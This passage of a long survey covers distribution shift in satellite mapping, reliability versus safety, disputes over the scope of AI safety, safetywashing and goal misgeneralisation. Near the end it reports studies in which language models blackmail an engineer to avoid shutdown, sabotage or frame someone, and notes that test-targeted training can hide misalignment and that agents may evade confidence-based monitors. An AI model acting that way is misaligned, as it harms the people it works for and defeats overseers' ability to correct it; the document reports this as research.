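The other task was to estimate household wealth from images of 19,669 African villages, in countries absent from the training data. Over all villages, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.78, compared with 0.82 in the training countries. The overall correlation overstates how well the model transfers, because much of it comes from telling towns from countryside. Among rural villages alone, the correlation in new countries was about 0.46, compared with 0.60 for a model whose training data included those countries.

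Three training methods designed to make models robust to such changes did no better than ordinary training on either task. The networks were small by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. A newer test, *OT on the Map* (2026), uses the same land-use images but divides them into 25 countries or regions, because conditions vary widely within a continent. It keeps only images from 2016 and 2017, so that differences between years are not mistaken for differences between places.

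For the wealth figures, Koh and colleagues divided the villages within each training country at random, so neighbouring villages with overlapping images could end up on opposite sides of the split. A model can then score well partly by memorising the neighbourhood. The researchers considered this acceptable because memorising becomes a workable strategy as labels cover more of a country. But it raises scores in the training countries, which makes the gap between them and new countries look wider.

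### Why nearby pixels flatter a model

Places close together tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Ground data usually come in clusters, because a survey team measures many plots in one area. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the plots for testing, almost every test plot has a close neighbour in the training set. This violates the requirement of an ordinary test that the test data be independent of the training data.

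Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the effect can be. Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon both had good reported validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. To find out how this was possible, the researchers built a similar model from an unusually large forest inventory of 11.8 million trees in five countries. They condensed the inventory into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and predicted the mass of living trees in each from satellite measurements, climate and terrain.

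The study used cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set for a model trained on the rest. The parts are usually random, but in spatial cross-validation each part is a separate geographical cluster, so the model has to predict for areas where it had no training data. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forest mass that the model accounts for.

| Test | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
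|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82.0 |

Under the spatial test, the model's error was only about 5% smaller than that of a rule that ignores all the satellite data. When the researchers also removed training squares within a growing distance of each test square, $R^2$ fell from about 0.50 with no exclusion zone to 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. Forest mass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart.

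A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model, and the satellite and climate data were enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model had therefore probably learned to recognise where a square was and return the values of its neighbours. A chest X-ray model that relies on signs that a portable machine was used takes the same kind of shortcut, and both fail for the same reason when they are moved to a new place.

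### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ploton and colleagues concluded that random cross-validation is "inherently invalid" for maps. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected in their 2021 paper *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. In their experiment on forest mass, random cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. When the plots were strongly clustered, both methods gave inaccurate estimates, but spatial cross-validation was further off and too pessimistic about the map's accuracy.

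A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's average error is 50 tonnes per hectare close to the training plots and 80 far from them. Random cross-validation tests it close to the plots and reports about 50. Spatial cross-validation tests it far away and reports about 80. The map's true average error depends on how much of the map is close to a plot:

| Share of the map close to a plot | True average error | Random test | Spatial test |
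|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 6 too low | 24 too high |
| 20% | 74 | 24 too low | 6 too high |

So neither method is right in general. Wadoux and colleagues recommend choosing new test locations at random from the entire map, which gives an unbiased estimate of its average accuracy. In central Africa, however, this means sending teams to random points in remote forest. Milà and colleagues proposed another approach in 2022, which is to hold out data so that the distances between test and training plots match the distances between the map's pixels and the plots.

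The two sides are partly estimating different errors. A government that wants its total forest carbon needs the average error, which spatial cross-validation can overestimate. Someone making a decision about one valley 200 km from the nearest plot needs the error there, which can differ from the average. The objection to spatial cross-validation also doesn't affect Ploton's finding that satellite data barely improved on predictions from coordinates.

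Errors in such maps also spread. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that map-makers often publish the maps as open data and that other researchers use them as inputs for further maps.

### The area of applicability

Map-makers can also mark where a model's stated accuracy no longer applies. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the area of applicability as the area where the cross-validation error holds on average. They were responding to maps such as one of soil nematodes, which gave values for central Africa and north-east Asia without training data from either.

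A model's own uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to its accuracy far outside the training data. Ploton and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Researchers often use disagreement among the trees to measure uncertainty, but the trees can agree closely there and all be wrong.

Meyer and Pebesma instead measure how unusual the inputs are. They rescale each input variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiply it by its importance in the model. For a new location $k$, they find the distance to the most similar training point and divide it by $\bar d$, the average distance between training points:

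$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar d}$$

The dissimilarity index is 0 for a location identical to a training point, and above 1 if the location's closest match in the training data is further away than training points typically are from each other.

Suppose a model predicts forest mass from rainfall and temperature, and rainfall is twice as important. It has three training plots, with these rescaled values:

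| | Rainfall | Temperature | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot A | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| Plot B | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Plot C | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |

The weighted distances are 2.24 between A and B, 2.83 between B and C, and 4.12 between A and C, so their mean $\bar d$ is 3.06. Suppose a new location has the same temperature as plot C but rainfall two standard deviations higher, which puts it at (6, 1). Its distance to C is 4, so its index is 4/3.06 = 1.31. A second location has the same rainfall as C but a temperature two standard deviations higher, which puts it at (2, 3). Its distance to C is 2, so its index is 0.65. Both locations are equally far from C before weighting, but the first has a higher index because the model depends more on rainfall.

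The cut-off comes from the training plots. Each one gets an index based on its nearest neighbour in a different part of the cross-validation. If every plot is its own part, A and B score 0.73 and C scores 0.92. Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off at the 95th percentile, here about 0.90, so the hotter location is inside the area of applicability and the wetter one is outside. They later changed the rule to the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for assessing spatial models. The new cut-off here is 0.97, which classifies both locations the same way as before. A real map would have far more than three training plots.

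In 972 simulated mapping tasks, where the researchers knew the true values everywhere, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly, and the error outside was considerably higher. This is good evidence that the index detects covariate shift. But the simulations computed the true values from climate variables with one formula for all of Europe, so the relation between inputs and answer was the same everywhere. The index would not flag the metal roofs, which look the same in two countries but mean different things.

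If developers hold out whole regions when they split their data, the distances between held-out and training data grow, and so does the cut-off. More of the map then falls inside the area of applicability, but with a larger stated error.

A single unusual training point can also bring a whole region inside the cut-off. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore counts how many training points lie within the cut-off distance of each location. Map-makers can use this count to distinguish predictions supported by one plot from those supported by fifty.

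This is close to the second ability that Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016, recognising when a model is likely to perform badly. It works before anyone makes a prediction and needs no labels from the new place. However, it suits models with a few dozen meaningful inputs, which a neural network that starts from raw pixels does not have.

### Earth-observation foundation models

Developers have pretrained large networks on millions of satellite images, hoping the networks would work across regions and sensors with few new labels. These Earth-observation foundation models should transfer better to a new place than a network trained from scratch.

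Marsocci and colleagues tested this on Chinese land-cover images. They compared 12 foundation models with two networks that had not been pretrained, a UNet (a standard convolutional network for labelling pixels) and a ViT (a vision transformer). They scored every model in mIoU on ordinary test images and on regions missing from its training labels.

| Model | Pretraining images | Ordinary test | New regions | Share lost |
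|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP | High-resolution, with text | 69.2 | 36.5 | 47% |
| Scale-MAE | High-resolution | 67.2 | 34.9 | 48% |
| UNet | None | 60.5 | 30.1 | 50% |
| ViT | None | 59.3 | 22.8 | 62% |
| CROMA | 10-metre optical and radar | 51.8 | 18.4 | 65% |
| Prithvi | 30-metre optical | 46.8 | 16.8 | 64% |

In the new regions, every model lost 45% to 67% of its score, and the plain UNet beat nine of the 12 foundation models. The three that beat it had been pretrained on high-resolution images similar to the test images, and they had also led on the ordinary test. The top five models were the same in both tests, which is roughly what accuracy on the line would predict.

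Differences between the tests may explain part of the drop. The new regions had a different mix of land cover and lacked five minor classes, so the two columns come from tests of different difficulty. The comparison also put the foundation models at a disadvantage, because the researchers froze their pretrained parameters and trained only the final stage, while the UNet and ViT were trained entirely on the task's own images. Unfreezing one foundation model, DOFA, raised its ordinary score from about 43 to 64, but unfreezing RemoteCLIP lowered its score from 69 to 56.

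Pretraining helps more when labels are scarce, which is the usual situation in a new place. With all the labels, the UNet was among the top two models on six of 11 tasks. With a tenth of the labels, it was among the top two on only two tasks, while CROMA was among the top two on six. On crop types in South Sudan, cutting the labels to a tenth reduced the UNet's score from 47.6 to 13.9 and CROMA's from 49.4 to 36.8. Results on individual tasks can be erratic, though. On field boundaries in South-East Asia, CROMA scored higher with a tenth of the labels (38.5) than with all of them (25.7).

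Another way to test robustness is to damage the images, as ImageNet-C does. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied 12 kinds of damage, including haze, cloud, motion blur and gaps in the data, to high-resolution images. In classifying whole scenes, models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of an image lost more than 20 points on average, and those pretrained to match images with text lost 5 to 8. In labelling every pixel, the fill-in models lost somewhat more than the image-text models but still usually scored higher on the damaged images, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest drop would often get the worse map. The benchmark includes no ordinary supervised network, so it can't show whether pretraining on satellite images made models more robust.

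*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on 19 datasets, updating all their parameters during training. No model did best everywhere. On the core set of tasks, Clay, which was pretrained on 70 million satellite and aerial images, came first, and a network pretrained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs came second. Satellite pretraining helped mainly on tasks that needed infrared or other invisible bands, such as mapping crops and burnt land, where the advantage reached about 10%.

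These scores measure ordinary accuracy, not transfer to new regions. Still, they make it unlikely that pretraining on satellite images has solved the transfer problem. Simumba and colleagues add that larger models tend to do better, but that scale has not brought the steady gains it has brought in language models.

### Mapping damage after a disaster

After an earthquake or a storm, rescuers want to know within hours which buildings are damaged. A model trained on earlier disasters must handle a new town, a new kind of damage and often a new camera angle. In PANGAEA's damage task, which compares images from before and after disasters around the world, the best foundation model scored 60.7 and the UNet 58.7, so a large network alone does not help much.

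After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, a Microsoft team worked with the American Red Cross to assess building damage from satellite imagery. People labelled part of the new image by hand, and the team trained a model on those labels and ran it on the rest of the scene. The process took less than two hours per image (Robinson et al., *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023).

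A later ground survey confirmed damage to 86% of the buildings the model marked as damaged, and the model found 80% of all the damaged buildings. For every 100 damaged buildings, it would mark about 93 buildings as damaged, 13 of them intact, and miss 20 damaged ones. This is accurate enough to decide where to send people first, but not to decide which families get help.

The method works because it avoids transfer. The labels come from the same town, day and camera, so spatial autocorrelation helps here, although it misleads researchers who test a model on neighbouring pixels. The result is one case in a small town, and the model would probably be of little use in the next disaster.

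### Who sets the accuracy requirements

Requirements for satellite maps come mostly from the organisations that commission or pay for them. The European Environment Agency, for example, specifies an accuracy of at least 85% for CORINE, its land-cover map of Europe, but this binds only the agency's suppliers. No authority approves a satellite map before release in the way that the FDA clears a medical device.

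For changes such as deforestation, the usual reference is a protocol by Olofsson and colleagues, *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (2014). It asks map-makers to check a random sample of locations and to correct the mapped area for the errors they find. The correction can be large. Suppose a map shows 200 km² of cleared land and 9,800 km² of intact forest. The sample shows that 90% of the land mapped as cleared really is, and that 1% of the land mapped as forest has in fact been cleared. The true cleared area is then

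$$0.90 \times 200 + 0.01 \times 9{,}800 = 278 \text{ km}^2$$

The map is right for 98.8% of the land and still misses more than a quarter of the clearing.

The protocol is voluntary, but countries can have a financial reason to follow it. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which pays countries for reducing emissions from deforestation, sets aside more of the credits when the estimate of those reductions is more uncertain, so a country with a poor map earns less.

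European farm policy comes closest to a binding rule. EU Regulation 2021/2116 requires member states to monitor farmland with satellite data, assess the quality of their monitoring system every year by a common method, and correct any deficiencies. These requirements apply to the whole system, and the regulation sets no minimum score for a model.

Research on transfer between places has continued without a product-safety regulator. People from IBM, NASA and the European Space Agency, which have their own uses for better maps, helped develop *GEO-Bench-2*. Simumba and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their benchmark does not assess whether a model's uncertainty is reliable, and that its data still lean towards Europe and North America. Meyer and Pebesma recommend publishing the area of applicability with every map, but map-makers decide whether to do so.

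## Reliability, safety and AI safety compared

The European Environment Agency wants its land-cover map to be at least 85% accurate, and IMVARIA had to keep the specificity of its lung software above 80%. A product that meets such a requirement is reliable. It may still be unsafe, and people can disagree about whether the work of meeting the requirement was AI safety research.

**Reliability** is the probability that a system meets its specified requirements for a given time under given conditions, so a system without a specification cannot fail in this sense.

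Carmakers' standards define **safety** as the absence of unreasonable risk. That risk comes from the whole system, which for a car includes the driver, the road, and the company that designs the warning light.

**AI safety** is a research field, not a property a detector can have. Its scope is disputed.

### Why reliability and safety come apart

*Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the standard argument for treating reliability and safety as separate properties. One of her main examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs unfolded during descent and produced spurious signals, which was normal. Colleagues had told the software's developers that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements. More reliable parts would not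 have helped, because the mistake lay in how the parts interacted.

A system can also be reliable as a whole and still do harm. A chemical plant may produce chemicals without interruption while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage can be worse. Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

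A reliability engineer could answer that the chemical plant had a bad specification. If the specification limits toxic releases, a plant that leaks is also unreliable, so reliability and safety coincide for that hazard. This seems right, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to write down. A vision model probably has many of these, because training images take the place of most of its specification.

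Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a component can be perfectly safe in one system and unsafe in another. The mammography software in St. Gallen fits that description because it did badly on only one make of machine.

### Three test cases

Suppose a company specifies a pedestrian detector for clear weather only and allows it to miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The detector meets this requirement. But the car it is installed in also drives in fog, where 1% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen and the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50.

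| Conditions | Encounters | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990,000 | 99 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 200 |

Two thirds of the misses happen in fog, but they do not count against the detector's reliability because its specification does not cover fog. Making the detector ten times better in clear weather would reduce the total only from 299 to about 210, while keeping the car out of fog would reduce it to 99 without changing the model. ISO 21448 already treats such a gap in the specification as a hazard, so car safety engineering today covers more than reliability in Leveson's sense.

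Suppose a much worse detector, which misses 1 pedestrian in 20, is used in a shuttle that crosses a campus at walking pace. In 99.8% of those misses, the detector flags its output as uncertain and the shuttle stops. Unflagged misses then occur once in 10,000 encounters, which is as good as the reliable detector in clear weather. However, the shuttle also stops for shadows and puddles, which makes it a poor way to get around campus.

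This design works only if stopping is harmless, which it isn't on a motorway, and if the system detects when its performance has degraded. The low-visibility investigation of Tesla concerns a function that apparently failed to detect this in time.

A model that finds people reliably in smoke, fog and darkness can help a rescue service search for survivors, but an attacker can mount the same model on an armed drone. Making the model more robust also makes the attacker more dangerous. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

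The same problem arises for systems much more capable than a person detector. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI system that faithfully pursues its users' goals carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current ways of aligning models plausibly increase this risk. They list robustness as one of the remedies. It therefore matters a great deal what a model is robust against, which is fog for the drone and presumably attempts to get around safeguards for the systems they discuss.

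### The dispute over scope

On the narrow view, AI safety concerns only very large harms from highly capable general systems. One example is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper addresses harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity" and sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but it gives a detailed technical strategy only for misuse and misalignment. A car that misreads fog would come under mistakes, if it counted at all. Still, DeepMind's plan draws on monitoring, uncertainty estimation and safety cases, which are also used in car safety.

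Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend a broad view of AI safety by counting published research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of about 2,800 papers. They then sorted these into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, and its representative papers include one that tests models on image corruptions. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", includes the papers on existential risk. They see the work on robust classifiers as a continuation of reliability engineering and conclude that AI safety belongs within the long tradition of technological safety.

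The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which partly explains the large share of robustness papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow field of use. That would have removed much of the work on particular scanners or road conditions, so the review can't be used to estimate how much of that work exists. They acknowledge that they stopped collecting papers in November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The review does show that many researchers before 2024 gave safety as the reason for work on ordinary failures.

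Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, want to broaden the field in a different direction. They compared the 2016 list of safety problems with real accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, which investigators attributed to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. Investigators also blamed the driver's over-reliance on the system and Tesla's weak method of checking that drivers were paying attention.

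A better vision model might have prevented both deaths, but Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were testing unfinished products on public roads and should have expected the model to fail, so they needed safeguards that did not depend on it. Dobbe later applied the same system-safety approach to the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes defining the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Under this definition, AI safety is neither limited to future catastrophes nor a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias or privacy counts, and so does work on robustness to fog, if the aim is to prevent harm.

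It is hard to tell researchers' aims from a paper. A paper on a method that gains one point of mIoU in snow may open with a sentence about self-driving cars even though the method was designed to win a benchmark. By this definition, the same algorithm could count as safety research in one laboratory but not in another.

### Safetywashing

Another proposal is to use scores instead of aims. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that a safety benchmark is a poor guide for safety research if models do better on it simply by becoming more capable. With such a benchmark, a company could train a larger model, as it would have done anyway, and present the higher score as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, also led the 2021 agenda, which had already favoured problems that greater capability would make worse. In the new work, the researchers try to identify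 those problems.

For language models, the researchers put the scores of about two dozen models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a matrix $B$. They standardised each column and found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

They then computed the rank correlation between $c$ and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

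| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises objects in odd real photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 15.2% |
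| PGD attacks, ImageNet | Withstands small deliberate changes to the image | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues count any correlation with capability below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. ImageNet-A is the closest benchmark in the table to a natural distribution shift, and it was almost indistinguishable from ordinary accuracy. This fits the pattern Miller and colleagues found in 2021.

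Calibration does better on this test, but only with the right measure. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome. It splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $a_c$ is the model's actual accuracy on answers to which it gives confidence $c$. Suppose one model always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16. Another always reports 100% and is right 92% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.0064 + 0.0736 = 0.08, which is better, although every one of its mistakes comes with complete confidence. On ImageNet, the Brier score had a correlation of 98.5% with accuracy.

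Greater capability does not seem to automatically give a model the ability to tell when it is wrong, which Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016. The evidence is limited because the test used ordinary photographs, not images from changed conditions.

Ren and colleagues report that early research on image corruptions used measures that control for capability, such as the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. They say later work drifted towards measures that improve automatically as models become more capable.

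In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, one reader pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, and that their makers may have put more safety work into them. The results of that work could then be mistaken for an effect of capability. The same reader noted that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the models and don't prove a causal link, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist. The summary also acknowledges that correlations change, and that the correlation for TruthfulQA had been lower among weaker models.

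A rank correlation of 97.9% means that the models come out in nearly the same order on both tests, but even the best of them may not be good enough for a car or a scanner. The correlation also doesn't help a hospital that already owns a weak model, or a carmaker whose processor has room only for a small one. The argument is about where safety researchers should spend their effort. It is not a reason for manufacturers to stop testing in fog, since a benchmark that closely follows capability may still measure failures that kill people.

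### Goal misgeneralisation

Research on more general systems still deals with part of the distribution shift problem, in a different form. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. In one video game, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully past obstacles and enemies to the end, often ignoring the coin. It had learned something that matched the intended goal during training but not once the coin was moved.

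*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which a system is merely incompetent under new conditions, such as an agent that falls into every pit in an unfamiliar level. The two failures need different remedies. If an agent plans ahead by using one component to predict what will happen and another to judge how good the result would be, improving its predictions makes it more competent in new places. But if its judgement is biased, better predictions also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

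Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels can reduce the problem, because some levels then show the agent that the coin and the end of the level are different things. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how rare those levels can be. Let $V(\pi,e)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ in level $e$, and $V^*(e)$ the best possible score there. The usual training objective maximises the average score, while the alternative minimises the largest shortfall, or regret:

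$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[V(\pi,e)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\pi\ \max_e\big[V^*(e)-V(\pi,e)\big]$$

Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels, and collecting it scores 1. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.99, and an agent that looks for the coin averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce either agent. But in the remaining level, the agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1, and the agent that looks for the coin has none.

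The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, and impossible when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than the usual method, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest regret. The approach still needs a training level in which the intended goal and the unintended one lead to different behaviour. If the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that goes to the end both have zero regret.

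### Whether good behaviour carries over

For language models, the practical question is whether training a model to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, and the researchers think it did not prepare the model for situations where it acts on its own.

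The baseline model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI that does not misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on new examples in which the AI also explains the values behind its choice reduced the rate to about 3%.

However, training on cases that resemble the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

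Training data that looked less like the test worked better. The researchers wrote chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice in line with Anthropic's published principles. Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these chats worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles, the rate was 19%.

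A company ran these experiments on its own models, which are now older, and the audits rely on AI. But the result is inconvenient for the company, since training on the test was the easy option.

What a model learned earlier also affects how its alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models adopted different values in new situations.

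### How this compares with a vision model in fog

Some of these results closely resemble findings in vision research. ImageNet-C has a rule against training on its corruptions. Training on the imitation dilemmas deliberately broke the equivalent rule, and the test score lost its value in the same way. With zero misbehaviour as the ceiling, the training closed about 86% of the gap on the test and apparently none of it in the audits. Li and Wichers's pair of models resembles the two vision models that scored the same on ImageNet but ten points apart on LAION-C.

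In vision, the closest counterpart to goal misgeneralisation is shortcut learning. The chest X-ray model that learned to recognise portable machines still recognises them well in the next hospital, but it is detecting the machine rather than disease.

A radiologist or a biopsy can usually establish what an X-ray showed, so researchers can measure the loss in accuracy once they have labels. There is no such label for how an assistant should act in a dilemma. Anthropic measures its models against principles it wrote itself, mostly using other models as judges.

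A language model may also recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario became public, so that it could not be in their pretraining data. Test images seen in training can inflate a vision model's score too, but an image classifier does not score well by recognising that it is being tested.

The largest difference is the effect of greater capability. Larger pretrained vision models have mostly lost less accuracy in bad conditions, and a car that sees better in fog is a better car, other things equal. But greater capability makes an agent with the wrong goal better at reaching that goal. Its actions look competent and it may not be uncertain, so a monitor that checks for confusion or low confidence would probably miss the problem.

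## Whether robustness survived mainly as reliability engineering

To say that robustness research survived mainly as reliability engineering, and not as AI safety research, is to make four claims:

1. General research on robust vision shrank after 2022.
2. Work on distribution shift continued in driving, medical imaging and satellite imagery.
3. It continued because deployed products, standards and regulators demanded it.
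4. The work that continued is reliability engineering and not AI safety research.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if general research also grew, "mainly" would be wrong even if the other claims were true.

### Counts of published papers

Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, sorted 26,104 papers from 2023 to 2025 into 35 topics by searching their titles and abstracts for key phrases. A paper could count towards several topics. The papers come from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and from ICLR and NeurIPS, which cover machine learning in general. NeurIPS papers from 2025 are not included.

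Papers on vision-language models and other large language models rose from 16% of the total in 2023 to 40% in 2025. The category that combines robustness with unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and safety also grew steadily. Medical and biological imaging rose consistently, driving was broadly stable with a slight increase, and remote sensing rose a little.

These trends appear to contradict the claim that general research shrank, but Lin's robustness group includes both papers on image classifiers in fog and papers on whether chatbots give safe answers. The number of language-model papers rose so fast that it could account for all the group's growth and hide a decline in work on image classifiers.

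In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) grouped language-model papers from 2019 to 2024 by subject. One group, "LLM Security & Adversarial Robustness", had 55 papers at NeurIPS and 35 at ICLR. Those papers mostly concern deliberate attacks rather than natural shift, but a search for "robustness" would find papers on both.

Keyword searches can also miscount when the keyword is an ordinary word. In Lin's count, the model that vision-language papers mention most often is ALIGN, which appears in 5.8% of their 2024 abstracts, compared with 0.3% for CLIP, a far more widely used model. Lin converted all text to lower case before searching, so the search probably counted every abstract in which researchers "align" images with text. "Robust" is also a common word, and many abstracts use it to praise methods that have nothing to do with distribution shift.

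Lin gives no figures for the robustness trend, only a curve. The text describes the curve as a share of papers, but the caption describes it as a score based on TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words. In its usual form, the weight of a word in an abstract is

$$w = f\,\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $f$ is how often the word occurs in the abstract, $N$ is the number of abstracts and $n$ the number that contain the word. If a quarter of all abstracts contain "robust", an abstract that uses it twice gets a weight of 2.8, and one that uses it three times gets 4.2. The curve could therefore rise because authors repeat the word more often, without one additional paper on the subject.

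### Shares and numbers

A topic's share of papers can fall even if its number of papers doesn't. By Lin's count, CVPR had 2,353 papers in 2023 and 2,871 in 2025. A topic with 5% of the papers in 2023 and 4.1% in 2025 would have had about 118 papers in both years, and the same number of people could have been working on it.

Whether language models displaced other work therefore depends on numbers as well as shares. Xia and colleagues asked a language model to read the title and abstract of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences and decide which concerned large language models. The share rose from 3% to 8% at CVPR between 2023 and 2024, and from 10% to 21% at NeurIPS. Applying these shares to Lin's totals gives a rough estimate of how many papers were about something else:

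| Conference | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | about 2,280 | about 2,500 |
| NeurIPS | about 3,000 | about 3,550 |

In that year at least, the conferences grew fast enough that other topics gained papers while losing share.

The estimate depends on what counts as a language-model paper. Lin's broader topic, which includes any work that combines images with language, covers 30.5% of NeurIPS papers in 2024, compared with the 21% that Xia and colleagues found. By 2025 it covered 39.5% of CVPR papers, leaving only about 1,740 outside it. Many of the papers it covers are vision papers that use a model such as CLIP, and a paper on how well CLIP works in snow, for example, is still about robust vision.

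Lin's totals include 4,372 ICLR papers for 2023 but only 2,260 for 2024, although the conference was growing. The 2023 figure probably includes rejected submissions, which would distort any trend that starts in that year.

Maharana and colleagues trace a steep rise in papers on continual test-time adaptation from 2022 to 2026. Most of that work is general research, using artificially damaged photographs that are not tied to any product. New tests of robustness for vision-language models also appeared in 2025 and 2026. The number of papers on general robust vision therefore probably did not shrink. The older kind of study, which trained an ordinary image classifier to withstand noise and blur, may have become less common, but neither count isolates it.

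The narrower claim that robust vision lost its place in AI safety research is much easier to defend. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included distribution shift in its 2016 list of problems, but Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has a detailed technical strategy only for misuse and misalignment.

### Whether work on shift continued in the three fields

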